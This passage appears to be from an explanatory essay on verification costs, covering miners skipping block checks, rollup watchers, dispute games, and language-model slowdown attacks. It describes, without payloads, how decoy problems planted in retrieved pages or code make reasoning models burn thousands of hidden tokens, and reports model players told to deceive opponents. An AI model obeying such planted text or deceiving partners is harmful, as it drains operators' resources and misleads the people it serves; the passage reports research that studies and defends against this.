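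Hacking Distributed (2016) had warned of the same weakness in a proposal to make miners reject any transaction that touched a particular investment fund, the DAO. An attacker could have sent a transaction that computed a million hashes and then called the fund. Miners would have done all the work before discovering that they had to reject the transaction, and they would have earned no fee for it.

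### What miners could gain by skipping or slowing the checks

The miner who included a transaction received its gas fees, and other miners were not paid for checking it. To see how much this mattered, Alharby and colleagues timed about 324,000 real contract transactions on a desktop computer and used the results to simulate mining.

With the cap of 8 million gas that applied at the time, a block took 0.23 seconds to check, and skipping the check raised a miner's income by less than 2%. With a cap of 128 million, a block took 3.18 seconds to check, and a miner with a tenth of the computing power gained about 22% by skipping it. Small miners gained the most because they have more of other miners' blocks to check.

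These figures assume full blocks in which every transaction runs a program, so they are a worst case for ordinary use. An attacker could exceed them, since the slow programs that Perez and Livshits generated would have taken far longer than 0.23 seconds under a similar cap.

A miner could put slow programs in its own blocks to delay its rivals. The fee did not deter this, because the miner paid it to itself. *Sluggish Mining* (Fiz Pontiveros, Ferreira Torres and State, 2019) presents programs designed for this purpose and identifies conditions under which the strategy was profitable despite the gas cap.

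Suppose one of ten equal miners fills its blocks with code that takes the others three seconds to check, all other blocks take no time to check, and miners stop mining while they check. After each of its blocks, the miner can mine alone for three seconds, which gives it about a 2.5% chance of finding the next block before anyone else starts. Its share of blocks rises from 10% to about 10.2%. If its blocks took 90 seconds to check, its share would rise to about 19%.

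Although stalling an opponent never raised a program's own score in the 2013 tournament, it does raise a miner's income, because miners compete for a limited supply of blocks and one miner's lost time improves the others' chances. Stalled miners could protect their income by skipping the check, but then nobody would catch an invalid block.

### After Ethereum ended mining

Ethereum switched from mining to proof of stake in 2022, as Taverna and Paterson note. People now deposit ether to become validators. The system picks one validator at random to propose each block, and other validators vote on it. Because validators don't race to solve a puzzle, skipping a check no longer gives anyone a head start on the next block.

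A validator could still save computing by voting without checking. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) studies blockchains such as Tendermint, in which a large enough majority of votes makes a block final. It finds that without extra incentives, selfish validators rely on others to do the checking. The model doesn't describe Ethereum's rules, but Ethereum's validators face a similar temptation if checking becomes expensive.

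Ethereum's nodes can still run out of computing power. Blockworks reported that in 2023 two popular programs used too much of it on "mostly worthless" votes about blocks. In one period of about six minutes, only 30.7% of validators took part, and the network temporarily stopped finalizing new blocks.

A blockchain can relieve the pressure on its nodes by agreeing on the order of transactions first and running them later, which gives nodes more time. In an illustration by Amores-Sesar, Baig and colleagues (2026), this triples the time available for running transactions.

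Another way is to make the block's creator supply a short proof that the results are correct, which nodes can check without running the transactions. Most of the computing would then fall on the creator. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought in 2017 that such proofs took too much computing for most uses. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation announced that software could produce them in real time, though not yet securely enough for the main network.

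### Optimistic rollups and watchers who stop watching

An optimistic rollup reduces the load on a blockchain by processing transactions elsewhere. An operator runs them and posts the data and results to the main chain. Anyone may check the results and dispute them, usually within seven days, and undisputed results stand. A rollup therefore accepts results by default, unlike a resolver or an honest blockchain node, whose default is to refuse.

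*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models an operator and a single watcher who both put up a stake. If the watcher proves that a result is false, the operator loses its stake and the watcher receives half of it. A watcher who disputes a correct result loses its own stake.

In Landis's example, the stake is 24 times the cost of a check, and a successful theft is worth 24 times the stake. The table shows payoffs in multiples of the cost of a check, with the operator's payoff first. It treats the profit from honest work as zero.

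| | Watcher checks | Watcher doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator is honest** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Operator cheats** | −24, 11 | 576, 0 |

If the operator is always honest, the watcher loses 1 by checking, so it stops checking. The operator then gains 576 by cheating. If the operator always cheats, the watcher checks every time. Neither extreme is stable. In equilibrium, the operator cheats one time in 12 and the watcher skips one check in 25, so about one result in 300 is false and goes unchallenged.

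Landis gives different figures, in which the operator cheats about 30% of the time. They are not an equilibrium, because at that rate the watcher would profit from every check. The conclusion that honesty with constant checking is unstable still holds.

As in the example of Alice and Bobble, the operator cheats more often when checking costs more. Doubling the cost of a check doubles the rate of cheating, to one in six. When a check costs a third of the stake, the operator cheats two times in three. Above that cost, the watcher does better by disputing results at random than by checking them.

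Landis noted in 2023 that the dilemma was not yet a practical problem, because the major rollups had not opened the operator's role to outsiders. Frequent users also have a reason to check even if nobody pays them, since their own money is at risk.

### How false claims can drain an honest challenger

Rollups and similar systems need a way to settle disputes without making every node repeat the work. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed one for TrueBit, a system that lets people pay strangers to run large computations. The solver who did the work and the challenger who disputes it go through these steps:

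1. The solver divides the computation into, say, ten equal stretches and posts a hash of the computer's state at the end of each.
2. The challenger names the first hash that differs from its own.
3. They repeat this within the disputed stretch until they reach a single step.
4. The blockchain's nodes run that one step and declare a winner.

Either side loses if it fails to answer in time. A computation of a trillion steps takes 12 rounds. With 256-bit hashes and a gigabyte of memory, the two sides post about eight kilobytes in total.

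The nodes' work is therefore tiny, but the challenger has to run all trillion steps to know which hash is wrong. A dishonest solver can make up the answer and the hashes with almost no computing, so the challenger could have to do billions of times as much computing as the solver. Only the deposit makes lying expensive, so it has to be large enough to pay for the challenger's work and the cost of the dispute.

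Deposits create another way to exhaust a challenger, because money staked in one dispute cannot be used in another at the same time. Suppose each false claim needs its own dispute, both sides stake the same amount, and the challengers together can afford n disputes at once. An attacker who posts n + 1 false claims loses n stakes, but the challengers have no money left to contest the last claim.

The attacker then has to lose as much as the challengers can put up, so the cost ratio in stakes is about one. In Landis's example the theft is worth 24 stakes, so the attack is profitable if n is less than 24. If the disputes happened one after another instead, the challenger would collect part of each lost stake and could continue indefinitely.

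An attacker may also gain from delay alone. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe a computation that decides who receives 1,000 ether, while a solver's deposit is only 10 ether. The party about to lose could pose as a solver and submit a false answer to postpone the result. The deposit should therefore depend on the value of a delay as well as the cost of the computation.

### Planting errors to keep checkers honest

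People paid to check can collect the money without checking and report that everything is fine. A reward for finding errors works better, but only if there are errors to find. To ensure that there are some, Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit requires the solver to submit a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000 and pays a jackpot to a checker who reports it.

The jackpot has to cover the cost of the checks that find nothing. If a check costs $1, a checker who finds one planted error per 1,000 tasks needs a jackpot of at least $1,000 to break even. TrueBit never pays out more than a third of its fund at once, so the fund has to hold at least $3,000. The size of the fund therefore limits how expensive a computation people will check. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that users would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation.

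Planted errors must also be unpredictable. If a solver could tell a friend about a planted error, the friend would collect the jackpot without checking anything. If only one organisation planted errors, Landis warns, watchers might check only that organisation's results. He suggests also hiding rewards in correct results, in places that only someone who ran the computation would find. These rewards make checking worthwhile even when the operator is honest, provided that their average value per check is at least the cost of checking.

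Landis also considers having the main chain check results at random. With the payoffs in his example, the chain would have to check more than 96% of them to deter cheating, so it would save almost no work.

Alharby and colleagues simulated a network that devoted 4% of its computing power to deliberately producing invalid blocks. Under the cap of 8 million gas, a miner with a tenth of the computing power lost about 5% of its income by skipping checks. Under a cap of 128 million, the same miner still gained 13.6% by skipping them, down from about 22% without the planted blocks. When checks take longer, the system has to plant more invalid blocks to deter skipping, and honest miners have to spend time checking those too.

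Fines are a simpler remedy. Reynouard and colleagues found that fining validators caught breaking the rules makes honest checking an equilibrium that holds despite small changes in the number of selfish or malicious validators. If errors are also planted deliberately, the equilibrium holds for any number of such validators up to a fixed threshold.

They also considered whether selfish validators could police one another with a strategy like tit for tat, blocking the chain for a few blocks whenever someone votes without checking. A malicious validator could defeat this by imitating a selfish one, provoking the others into blocking the chain.

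## Language models made to reason too long

When a language model reads a web page, a contract or another agent's code, the author of that text pays nothing for the computing, even if the text makes the model reason for much longer than usual. On Ethereum, by contrast, whoever sends a slow transaction normally pays for the computing it causes.

This can happen because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It may try one approach, notice an error, go back and try another. It produces these steps one token at a time, and each token takes computing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, use a simple approximation for what a request costs the company that runs the model:

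cost = κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here κ is the cost of one token. The company can limit the input before the model starts, but the number of reasoning tokens depends on how the model responds to it. A question of a few dozen tokens can lead to many thousands of reasoning tokens.

In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare attacks that slow neural networks with algorithmic complexity attacks on hash tables. An engineer can calculate the worst case for a hash table, but most studies of neural networks have only found inputs that take a long time, without showing that no other input takes longer.

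A problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how long a model will reason about it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on several kinds of problem. The models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suspect that models reason longest when they can check each small step, because they then keep finding things to correct.

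An attacker can exploit this by asking the model a question that takes a lot of reasoning, or by planting an unrelated problem in text the model will read while answering another user. *CODE* (2026), a study of attacks through poisoned document collections, cites earlier findings that hostile text can cause needless rounds of verification even when the question is simple.

### Decoy problems in material the model reads

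Kumar and colleagues studied applications that look up material before they answer. When a user asks a question, the application fetches a web page where an attacker has planted a decoy problem. If the attack works, the model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question without mentioning the decoy. A user with a flat subscription sees a normal answer, while the application's operator pays for the extra tokens.

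The researchers tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, on 350 questions from FreshQA and SQuAD, which ask for facts, and MuSR, which has puzzles based on long stories. As a baseline, each model answered the same questions using the original material. The table shows the results for o1.

| Task | Reasoning tokens, original material | Reasoning tokens, with decoy | Increase | Accuracy before and after |
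|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: facts from a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 46-fold | 100%, 100% |
| FreshQA: facts from long articles | 570 | 7,150 | 13-fold | 91%, 95% |
| MuSR: where an object is | 720 | 7,320 | 10-fold | 34%, 30% |
| MuSR: who should do which job | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6-fold | 56%, 64% |
| MuSR: who committed a murder | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6-fold | 74%, 72% |

In every row, the decoy added about 330 tokens to the input and between 6,300 and 7,300 tokens to the reasoning. The 46-fold increase is so large mainly because o1 normally used only 160 tokens for the SQuAD questions. Gu and colleagues warn more generally that a large ratio may reflect a tiny baseline. For an operator who pays by the token, the 7,000 extra tokens matter more than the ratio.

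Other models were less affected. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the MuSR puzzles at most doubled in length. Accuracy fell less on factual questions than on the puzzles. Claude 3.7's score on the murder mystery puzzles fell from 80% to 66%.

Some early versions of the attack failed. In one case the model described the extra task as suspicious and answered from the story alone. In another it started the task, abandoned the calculation as too long and assumed a result. A program that simulates its opponent can't skip the computation in this way.

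An attacker doesn't need access to the target model. Decoys tuned on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys tuned on the smaller o1-mini worked less well on o1, lengthening its reasoning 2.9-fold.

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in the documentation, code and instruction files of 90 small software projects, then had coding agents work on the projects. These experiments are closer to the case of a program that inspects its partner's code. Reasoning increased most in OpenCode running the model Kimi K2.6, at 12.7-fold. The increase reached 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code. When the decoy was in the code itself, Claude Code's reasoning grew by only about a tenth. The finished software passed all its tests in every case.

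Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but a decoy raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. Under attack, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used 1,710 tokens, while its Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900.

### Short questions that take a lot of reasoning

The attacker in *ReasoningBomb* is a user with a flat-rate subscription. Such a user can send only a limited number of requests, so they do the most damage by making each one use as much computation as possible. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that look like ordinary questions, and tested them on ten models. Eight were reasoning models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

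In the most effective version, the puzzles averaged 181 tokens. The table compares them with three sets of honest questions, using averages across the eight reasoning models.

| Questions | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 1,222 |
| SimpleBench: reasoning puzzles | 4,276 |
| AIME 2024: a mathematics competition | 12,338 |
| *ReasoningBomb* puzzles | 19,263 |

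Liu and colleagues say the attack causes six to seven times as many tokens as benign questions, using the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench. The puzzles took only 1.6 times as much reasoning as the competition problems, so a student who asks for help with competition mathematics costs the company almost two-thirds as much as an attacker does.

Counting reasoning and answer together, GPT-5 produced about 6,800 tokens per puzzle, Claude 4.5 about 24,700 and MiniMax-M2 about 30,900. Under another version of the attack, NVIDIA's Nemotron averaged 32,530 tokens with hardly any variation, because it kept reaching its output limit. Gu and colleagues point out that such a figure depends as much on where the limit is set as on the attack.

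With even shorter puzzles, averaging 60 tokens, the models produced 287 tokens for each token of input. This figure leaves out what the attacker spent on training the puzzle writer and treats an input token as costing the attacker as much as an output token costs the company, so it isn't a ratio of their costs. The 46-fold increase in *OverThink* isn't a cost ratio either, because it compares the victim's computing under attack with its normal computing. Gu and colleagues found that most studies of these attacks report only the victim's side. For a decoy on a web page, the cost ratio also depends on how many applications read the page, because the attacker writes the decoy only once.

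Each team found its own attack stronger. In Kumar and colleagues' test on o1, *ReasoningBomb* lengthened the reasoning only 1.12-fold, while their own decoys lengthened it 14.6-fold. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the *OverThink* attack caused an average of 8,488 reasoning tokens, less than half as many as their own puzzles did. The teams used different models and questions and assumed different attackers, so neither comparison shows which attack is stronger in general.

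### Token limits and what they cost honest users

Detectors have not worked well against these attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested their decoys on three commercial or open-source guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's input, and none flagged anything. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model that judged both the question and the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together these flagged 1.6% of the attacks, only slightly more than the 1.1% of ordinary competition problems they flagged.

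Filtering the material before the model reads it can remove a decoy, but it can also remove what the user needs. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the MuSR stories. When the attacker wove the decoy into the story, filtering brought the reasoning back to its normal length, but accuracy fell from 60% to 40% or lower. When the decoy was generic, every answer after filtering was wrong and the reasoning was still about six times its normal length. Rewording the material gave accuracies of 40% and 50%. These figures are rough. Accuracy was 100% with a decoy and no defence, higher than the 60% without an attack, which suggests a small sample. The researchers applied the defences only to attacked material, so the results don't show how filtering would affect a user whose material was clean.

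A token limit doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. The company stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, whatever the reason for the length. Gu and colleagues separate such hard limits from methods that only encourage shorter reasoning:

| Method | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model at a fixed number of tokens | A cap on each response | A maximum length |
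| Stop when more reasoning seems unlikely to help | Conformal Thinking | A limit on the risk of error, under stated assumptions |
| Train the model to reason briefly | CoT-Valve, which cut reasoning on school mathematics from 741 tokens to 225 | Nothing, though the average falls |
| Ask the model to be brief | Concise CoT, which cut responses by about 48% | Nothing, and the model may ignore the request |

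The two methods in the lower half of the table save money on questions not designed as attacks, with little loss of accuracy, at least on the tasks their developers chose. Gu and colleagues found no test of any of the four methods against an attacker who adapts to the method.

OpenAI's "reasoning effort" setting for o1 also only encourages shorter or longer reasoning. A decoy raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 at low effort, and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. The low setting halved token use under attack, but o1 still used six times as many tokens as it normally would at high effort. Kumar and colleagues warn that hostile text might also influence a system that chooses the effort level automatically. They suggest basing that choice only on the user's question, which the attacker doesn't control.

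Liu and colleagues simulated the effect of hard limits on a server with eight graphics processors. They sent it short factual questions and replaced 10% of the questions with their puzzles.

| Limit on each response | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, 10% attacks | Computing time the attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27% |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43% |
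| 16,000 tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57% |
| 32,000 tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64% |

With a tenth of the questions replaced, the server handled half as many honest requests at the highest limit and 71% as many at the lowest. The replacement would lower the honest total by 10% even if the new questions were harmless. The rest of the loss comes from their length.

The low limits would cut off many honest users. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on the competition problems, which exceeds three of the four limits. Liu and colleagues say that companies often choose limits of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason, and the attack does the most harm at those limits. A model that reaches its limit may return an incomplete answer or none, and the user may still have to pay. In a game, the scoring software may also count a missing answer as a defection.

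The simulation probably overstates the damage to a busy commercial service, because it handled one request at a time and all the honest questions were short. Gu and colleagues cite a study of servers that process requests in batches, in which long responses alone did less harm than attacks on the servers' scheduling and memory.

They also describe a case in which a limit on total work blocked many honest requests. Small devices classified images themselves and sent those they classified with low confidence to a larger model. An attacker altered images so that the devices sent nearly all of them. A shared limit on requests from unidentified devices cut the delay for the slowest 1% of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the system then rejected 52.1% of honest requests from unidentified devices, up from 2.8%.

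Limits on single responses are also not enough when a model acts as an agent, because it may respond many times in one task. In one attack that Gu and colleagues describe, misleading descriptions of software tools led agents into chains of tool calls totalling more than 60,000 tokens. No single call has to be long, so the agent also needs a limit on the whole task.

### Models that write and read strategies

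In cooperation, a model can use this reasoning to work out what a partner will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models can predict a program's moves from its code. They asked ordinary language models for an immediate yes or no, and then asked them to think step by step before answering. Every model did better with the extra steps. Mistral Small went from 40% correct to 80%, and GPT-4.1 from 78% to 85%. A tight token limit would therefore make a model a worse judge of its partners, even without an attack. Of the 239 programs, the 85 that made random choices were harder to predict.

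Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play against each other by writing programs. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and each player could rewrite its program between matches after reading the opponent's previous one. During a match, the programs could also read each other's current code. The researchers gave the players one of three aims:

- **Payoff:** get the highest score.
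- **Cooperative:** get a high score without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- **Deceptive:** get the highest score, misleading the opponent where that helps.

They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gets a point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

The aims affected how the programs played. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against being exploited. But deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and cooperative players lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

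The researchers also calculated what would happen in a large population if the types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff type took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive players, depending on its starting mix.

The programs relied on reading their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that, although the players kept adapting to each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs simplified into variants of tit for tat. Much of the checking now happened between matches, when the model itself read the old code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had not penalized the players for computing, so saving computation was not the reason. But the change suggests that agents who meet repeatedly may not need a computationally heavy inspection of code every time.

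Agents trained by reinforcement learning are usually neural networks, and one network can't interpret another's millions of numerical weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead expresses each agent's strategy as ordinary code and uses a language model as an "approximate interpreter" of it. The model reads the partner's code, writes a response, and revises it using the scores from play and tests of whether the code runs. Then the partner does the same.

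This worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents must gather food together. It puts program equilibrium into practice without proof search, but it gives up the guarantee that DUPOC gets from a sound proof system, because a model can misread its partner's code. The tasks also rewarded coordination, so a partner had little reason to write code that was hard to read.

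### Stalling a partner for gain

None of the slowdown or game experiments has an agent stall a negotiating or verifying partner to get a better result for itself. The slowdown studies measure the burden an attack places on a service. In *OverThink*, the attacker wants the model's answer to stay the same, and in *ReasoningBomb* the answer doesn't matter. The game studies measure the players' rewards. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's players gain from one another's moves, but neither their payoffs nor their instructions penalize reasoning. Lin and colleagues likewise define success by the rewards in the game.

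The closest case, described in Gu and colleagues' survey, is an attack on guardrails, which are models that check whether content is safe. Hostile text made the guardrail produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and a single poisoned document could delay every agent that shared the guardrail. These figures measure delay but don't show whether a guardrail that runs out of time lets the content through, which an attacker who wanted to be trusted would need.

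The cost of extra reasoning alone is unlikely to make a model give up checking in a large deal. GPT-5's average response to a *ReasoningBomb* puzzle costs about seven cents at the price Kumar and colleagues give, $10 per million tokens, while a check of Bobble's system could be worth up to $20,000 to Alice. The cost would matter more to an agent that makes thousands of small deals.

Time is a more plausible weakness. Liu and colleagues timed a mid-sized model on seven puzzles of increasing strength, and its responses took between 23 and 191 seconds. A buyer's agent with a one-minute deadline would have missed it on the slowest of these and had to fall back on its default action.

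An agent that checks code can delete the comments and replace the names without changing what the program does, a defence that a reader of news articles lacks. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, this hardly affected the best model's accuracy, but they did not try it against an attack. It would remove a decoy written in a comment but not a long calculation that determines the program's move.

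## Choosing a budget and a default action

An agent can't strip every slow calculation out of a partner's code, so it needs a limit on each check and a rule for what to do when a check reaches that limit. The best limit depends on the rule, and the best choice of each depends on how many partners are honest.

### A model with invented numbers

The model below is only an illustration. Its payoffs are those of the opening section, with R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The other numbers are invented:

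- 60% of partners are honest. They cooperate with an agent that cooperates with them. If the agent is going to defect, they defect too, and both sides get 0.
- The other 40% are attackers. They always defect, and their code uses up every step of the check.
- The agent's budget is 10 steps per check, which is enough to verify 90% of honest partners.
- Checking an honest partner takes 3 steps on average, including the 10% of cases that run to the limit.
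- Each step costs the agent 0.02, so a full check costs 0.2 and the average check of an honest partner costs 0.06.

The table shows what the agent earns per partner.

| Policy | From honest partners | From attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, and defect if the budget runs out | 0.6 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.06) = 1.044 | 0.4 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.080 | 0.964 |
| Check, and cooperate if the budget runs out | 0.6 × (2 − 0.06) = 1.164 | 0.4 × (−1 − 0.2) = −0.480 | 0.684 |
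| Cooperate without checking | 0.6 × 2 = 1.200 | 0.4 × (−1) = −0.400 | 0.800 |
| Defect without checking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent cooperates whenever a check times out, it earns less than it would by not checking at all. Every attacker makes the check time out, so the agent cooperates with all of them anyway, and the checks reduce its payoff by 0.116 per partner without ever changing its move.

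A trusting default looks better if some attackers don't stall. If the agent could identify half of them in a single step, it would earn 0.92. But an identified attacker gets 0 and could get the full temptation payoff of 3 by stalling, so these attackers would probably start stalling too. CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove defection, has this weakness. With a distrustful default like DUPOC's, an attacker gets 0 whether it stalls or not, and could earn up to 2 by becoming honest. The default may therefore change the share of honest partners, which the model treats as fixed.

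Distrust also lowers the agent's payoff. The agent fails to verify 6 partners in every 100 who would have cooperated, and loses 2 on each of them.

If h is the share of honest partners, checking with a distrustful default earns 1.74h − 0.2(1 − h), or 1.94h − 0.2. This is zero when h is about 0.103, so the agent does better by defecting without checking when fewer than about 10% of partners are honest. Cooperating without checking earns 3h − 1, which is higher than 1.94h − 0.2 when h is above about 0.75.

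### When to stop a check

A larger budget verifies more of the slow honest partners, but it lets each attacker use up more steps. Suppose the agent doubles its budget to 20 steps and verifies 95% of honest partners, with the newly verified ones finishing after 15 steps on average. It earns 0.051 more from honest partners and loses 0.08 more to attackers, so its total falls to 0.935. With these numbers, the larger budget is better only if at least 70% of partners are honest.

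The agent can also decide after each step whether to continue. After ten steps, 46 partners in every 100 are still undecided, and 40 of those are attackers. An eleventh step lowers the agent's payoff by 0.02 and raises it by 2 if it completes a verification, so it is worth taking only if it has more than a 1% chance of doing so. Since only 6 of the 46 are honest, an honest partner would need more than about a 1 in 13 chance of finishing on that step.

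The longer a check runs, the more likely the partner is an attacker. In the model, the probability rises from 40% at the start to 87% after ten steps. An agent that treats the delay as evidence will lower its estimate of success and give up. Fortnow's discounting did not provide this reason to stop. The agent also has to stop early enough to carry out its default action, because if it spends its last step on the check, it may fail to answer.

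### Waiting, or offering a smaller deal

The agent can take actions other than full cooperation or defection. Critch and colleagues point out that an agent still takes an action when it reaches no conclusion, even if that action is only a "further delay".

Reducing the size of the deal is not enough to make it a good default. If the agent offers a half-size deal to everyone it failed to verify, it gains 1 from each honest partner and loses 0.5 to each attacker. This group has 40 attackers and 6 honest partners, so the agent's total falls from 0.964 to 0.824.

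The smaller deal also has to be safer. For example, a buyer might pay for one item at a time, or only on delivery. If such a deal gains 1 with an honest partner and loses 0.1 to an attacker, it raises the total to 0.984. In general, the possible gain has to be at least 6.7 times the possible loss. Even then, an attacker who profits at all from the smaller deal has a small reason to stall, and honest partners have less reason to make their code easy to check.

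Waiting makes sense if something will change in the meantime. For example, the agent might have idle computers at night, when each step would take less away from its other work. But a partner with its own deadline may give up first, as BudgetBot does when its simulation takes more than a second. Some attackers also want to cause delay. Waiting is more useful if the agent asks the partner to use the time to simplify its code or prove that it will cooperate.

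### Asking the partner for a proof

Finding a proof usually takes far more computing than checking one, so the agent can leave the finding to its partner. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this proof-carrying code. In their case, the checker was an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer, and the partner was anyone who wanted to run code inside it. The method has four steps:

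1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory the code may read or change.
2. A fixed procedure turns the code into a logical statement that implies that the code obeys the policy.
3. The code's author proves this statement and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The kernel works out the statement again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.

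Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, short programs that select messages from a network. Their software took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, and the kernel's part took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Changing the code or the proof afterwards doesn't help an attacker, because either the check fails or the changed code is still safe. A digital signature would show only who wrote the code.

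Suppose every honest partner in the model supplies a proof that takes one step to check, and the agent refuses anyone whose proof fails. The agent then earns 0.6 × 1.98 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 1.18, close to the 1.2 it would earn if it could recognise honest partners without checking proofs.

A proof can also help an honest partner whom the agent would otherwise refuse. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example from Linux, which lets users add small programs to its kernel after an automatic safety check. One such program writes two records into an 800-byte space. The second starts where the first ends and may fill only the remaining space. The automatic check tracks the second record's starting point and length separately. Each could be as large as 800, so the check calculates that the record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step, 852-byte proof shows that the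 record can never go past byte 800.

Someone still has to find the proof. Necula and Lee had to write part of the explanation by hand for a program with a loop, and they warn that a proof can be exponentially longer than the program it describes. Designers can choose how to divide the work between the code's author and the checker. Necula writes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the versions with the smallest and most trustworthy checkers put almost all the work on the author, while his own uses a more complicated checker and requires less of the author.

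A proof also covers only what the policy specifies. Necula and Lee's policy covered memory access, which is easy to define. A buyer would need a formal definition of delivering the goods.

Attackers can also target the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier Linux proof checker. For some kinds of proof step, it accepted the conclusion the user supplied without checking it. The researchers showed that an attacker could use forged proofs to get unsafe programs into the kernel.

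An attacker might also send a long, malformed proof to waste the kernel's time. Keel, the researchers' replacement, therefore gives each check a time allowance and a memory allowance, both proportional to the size of the input, so an attacker has to send twice as much data to double the kernel's maximum work. Keel deducts from these allowances before every loop, search or memory request that depends on the input. The researchers proved in Lean that Keel stays within these limits and accepts only valid proofs. When Keel rejects a proof, the worst outcome is that the kernel refuses a safe program.

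### Puzzles and deposits

Before starting a check, an agent can also require the other agent to do some computation. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed this kind of requirement for email. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time, so that one solution can't be used for many messages. In their example, a puzzle takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. The simplest puzzle they suggest is finding a square root modulo a 1,024-bit prime number, which takes about a thousand multiplications to solve and one to check.

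In *Client Puzzles* (1999), Juels and Brainard apply the idea to servers that run out of room for new connections. They compare such a server to a restaurant with 40 tables, where a saboteur books every table under false names. If each booking requires solving a puzzle that takes an hour, and the restaurant accepts bookings only one day ahead, a saboteur working alone can block at most 24 tables.

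Their server creates a puzzle by hashing a secret together with the time and the request. It then hashes the result again and sends the client the second hash and all but k bits of the first. The client has to find the missing bits by trial and error, and each extra bit doubles the work. The server doesn't need to store anything, because it can recreate the puzzle from its secret when the solution arrives. It can also wait until an attack begins before using puzzles, and make them harder as the attack gets worse.

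In the model, a puzzle that takes 10 steps to solve would bring the cost ratio down to about one, because an attacker would spend as many steps on the puzzle as the agent spends on the check. If each step reduces an honest partner's payoff as much as it reduces the agent's, the puzzle would take 0.2 from a deal worth 2. But a puzzle can't make a trusting default safe. A staller gains 3 under that default, so the puzzle would have to reduce its payoff by more than 3 to deter it, and honest partners would leave once the puzzle reduced theirs by more than 2.

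Checking solutions also takes computation. *On Non Parallelizable Deterministic Client Puzzle Scheme with Batch Verification Modes* warns that attackers can add to this load by sending nonsense as solutions. By Dwork and Naor's figures, 100 false solutions per second would keep one processor fully occupied.

Attackers may also solve the puzzles on other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be if spammers had hijacked a million machines. To keep spam to 1% of legitimate email volume, each machine could send only 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes.

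Some websites now use puzzles to deter automated visitors. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes one such system, Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser compute hashes before the page loads. If a puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes and a processor core computes two million per second, one core could solve a puzzle for each of 10,000 websites in just over five minutes. Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods, such as recognising automated software by its technical traits.

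One advantage of a deposit is that the agent can return it. Suppose each partner deposits 0.2, the cost of a full check, and loses it if the check runs to the limit. Attackers then pay for the steps they waste, much as the sender of an Ethereum transaction pays for gas even when the transaction runs out of it. The agent's total rises from 0.964 to 1.056. Honest partners lose 0.02 on average, because a tenth of them take too long to verify and lose their deposits.

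This arrangement gives the agent a reason to cheat, since it could keep a deposit by pretending that a check had run to the limit. Partners may insist that a third party hold the deposits and be able to repeat any check. Checks are easier to repeat if the limit counts steps, as gas does, instead of seconds. Deposits also tie up money, which an attacker can exploit, as with the challengers who could afford only so many disputes at once.

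### Checking partners at random

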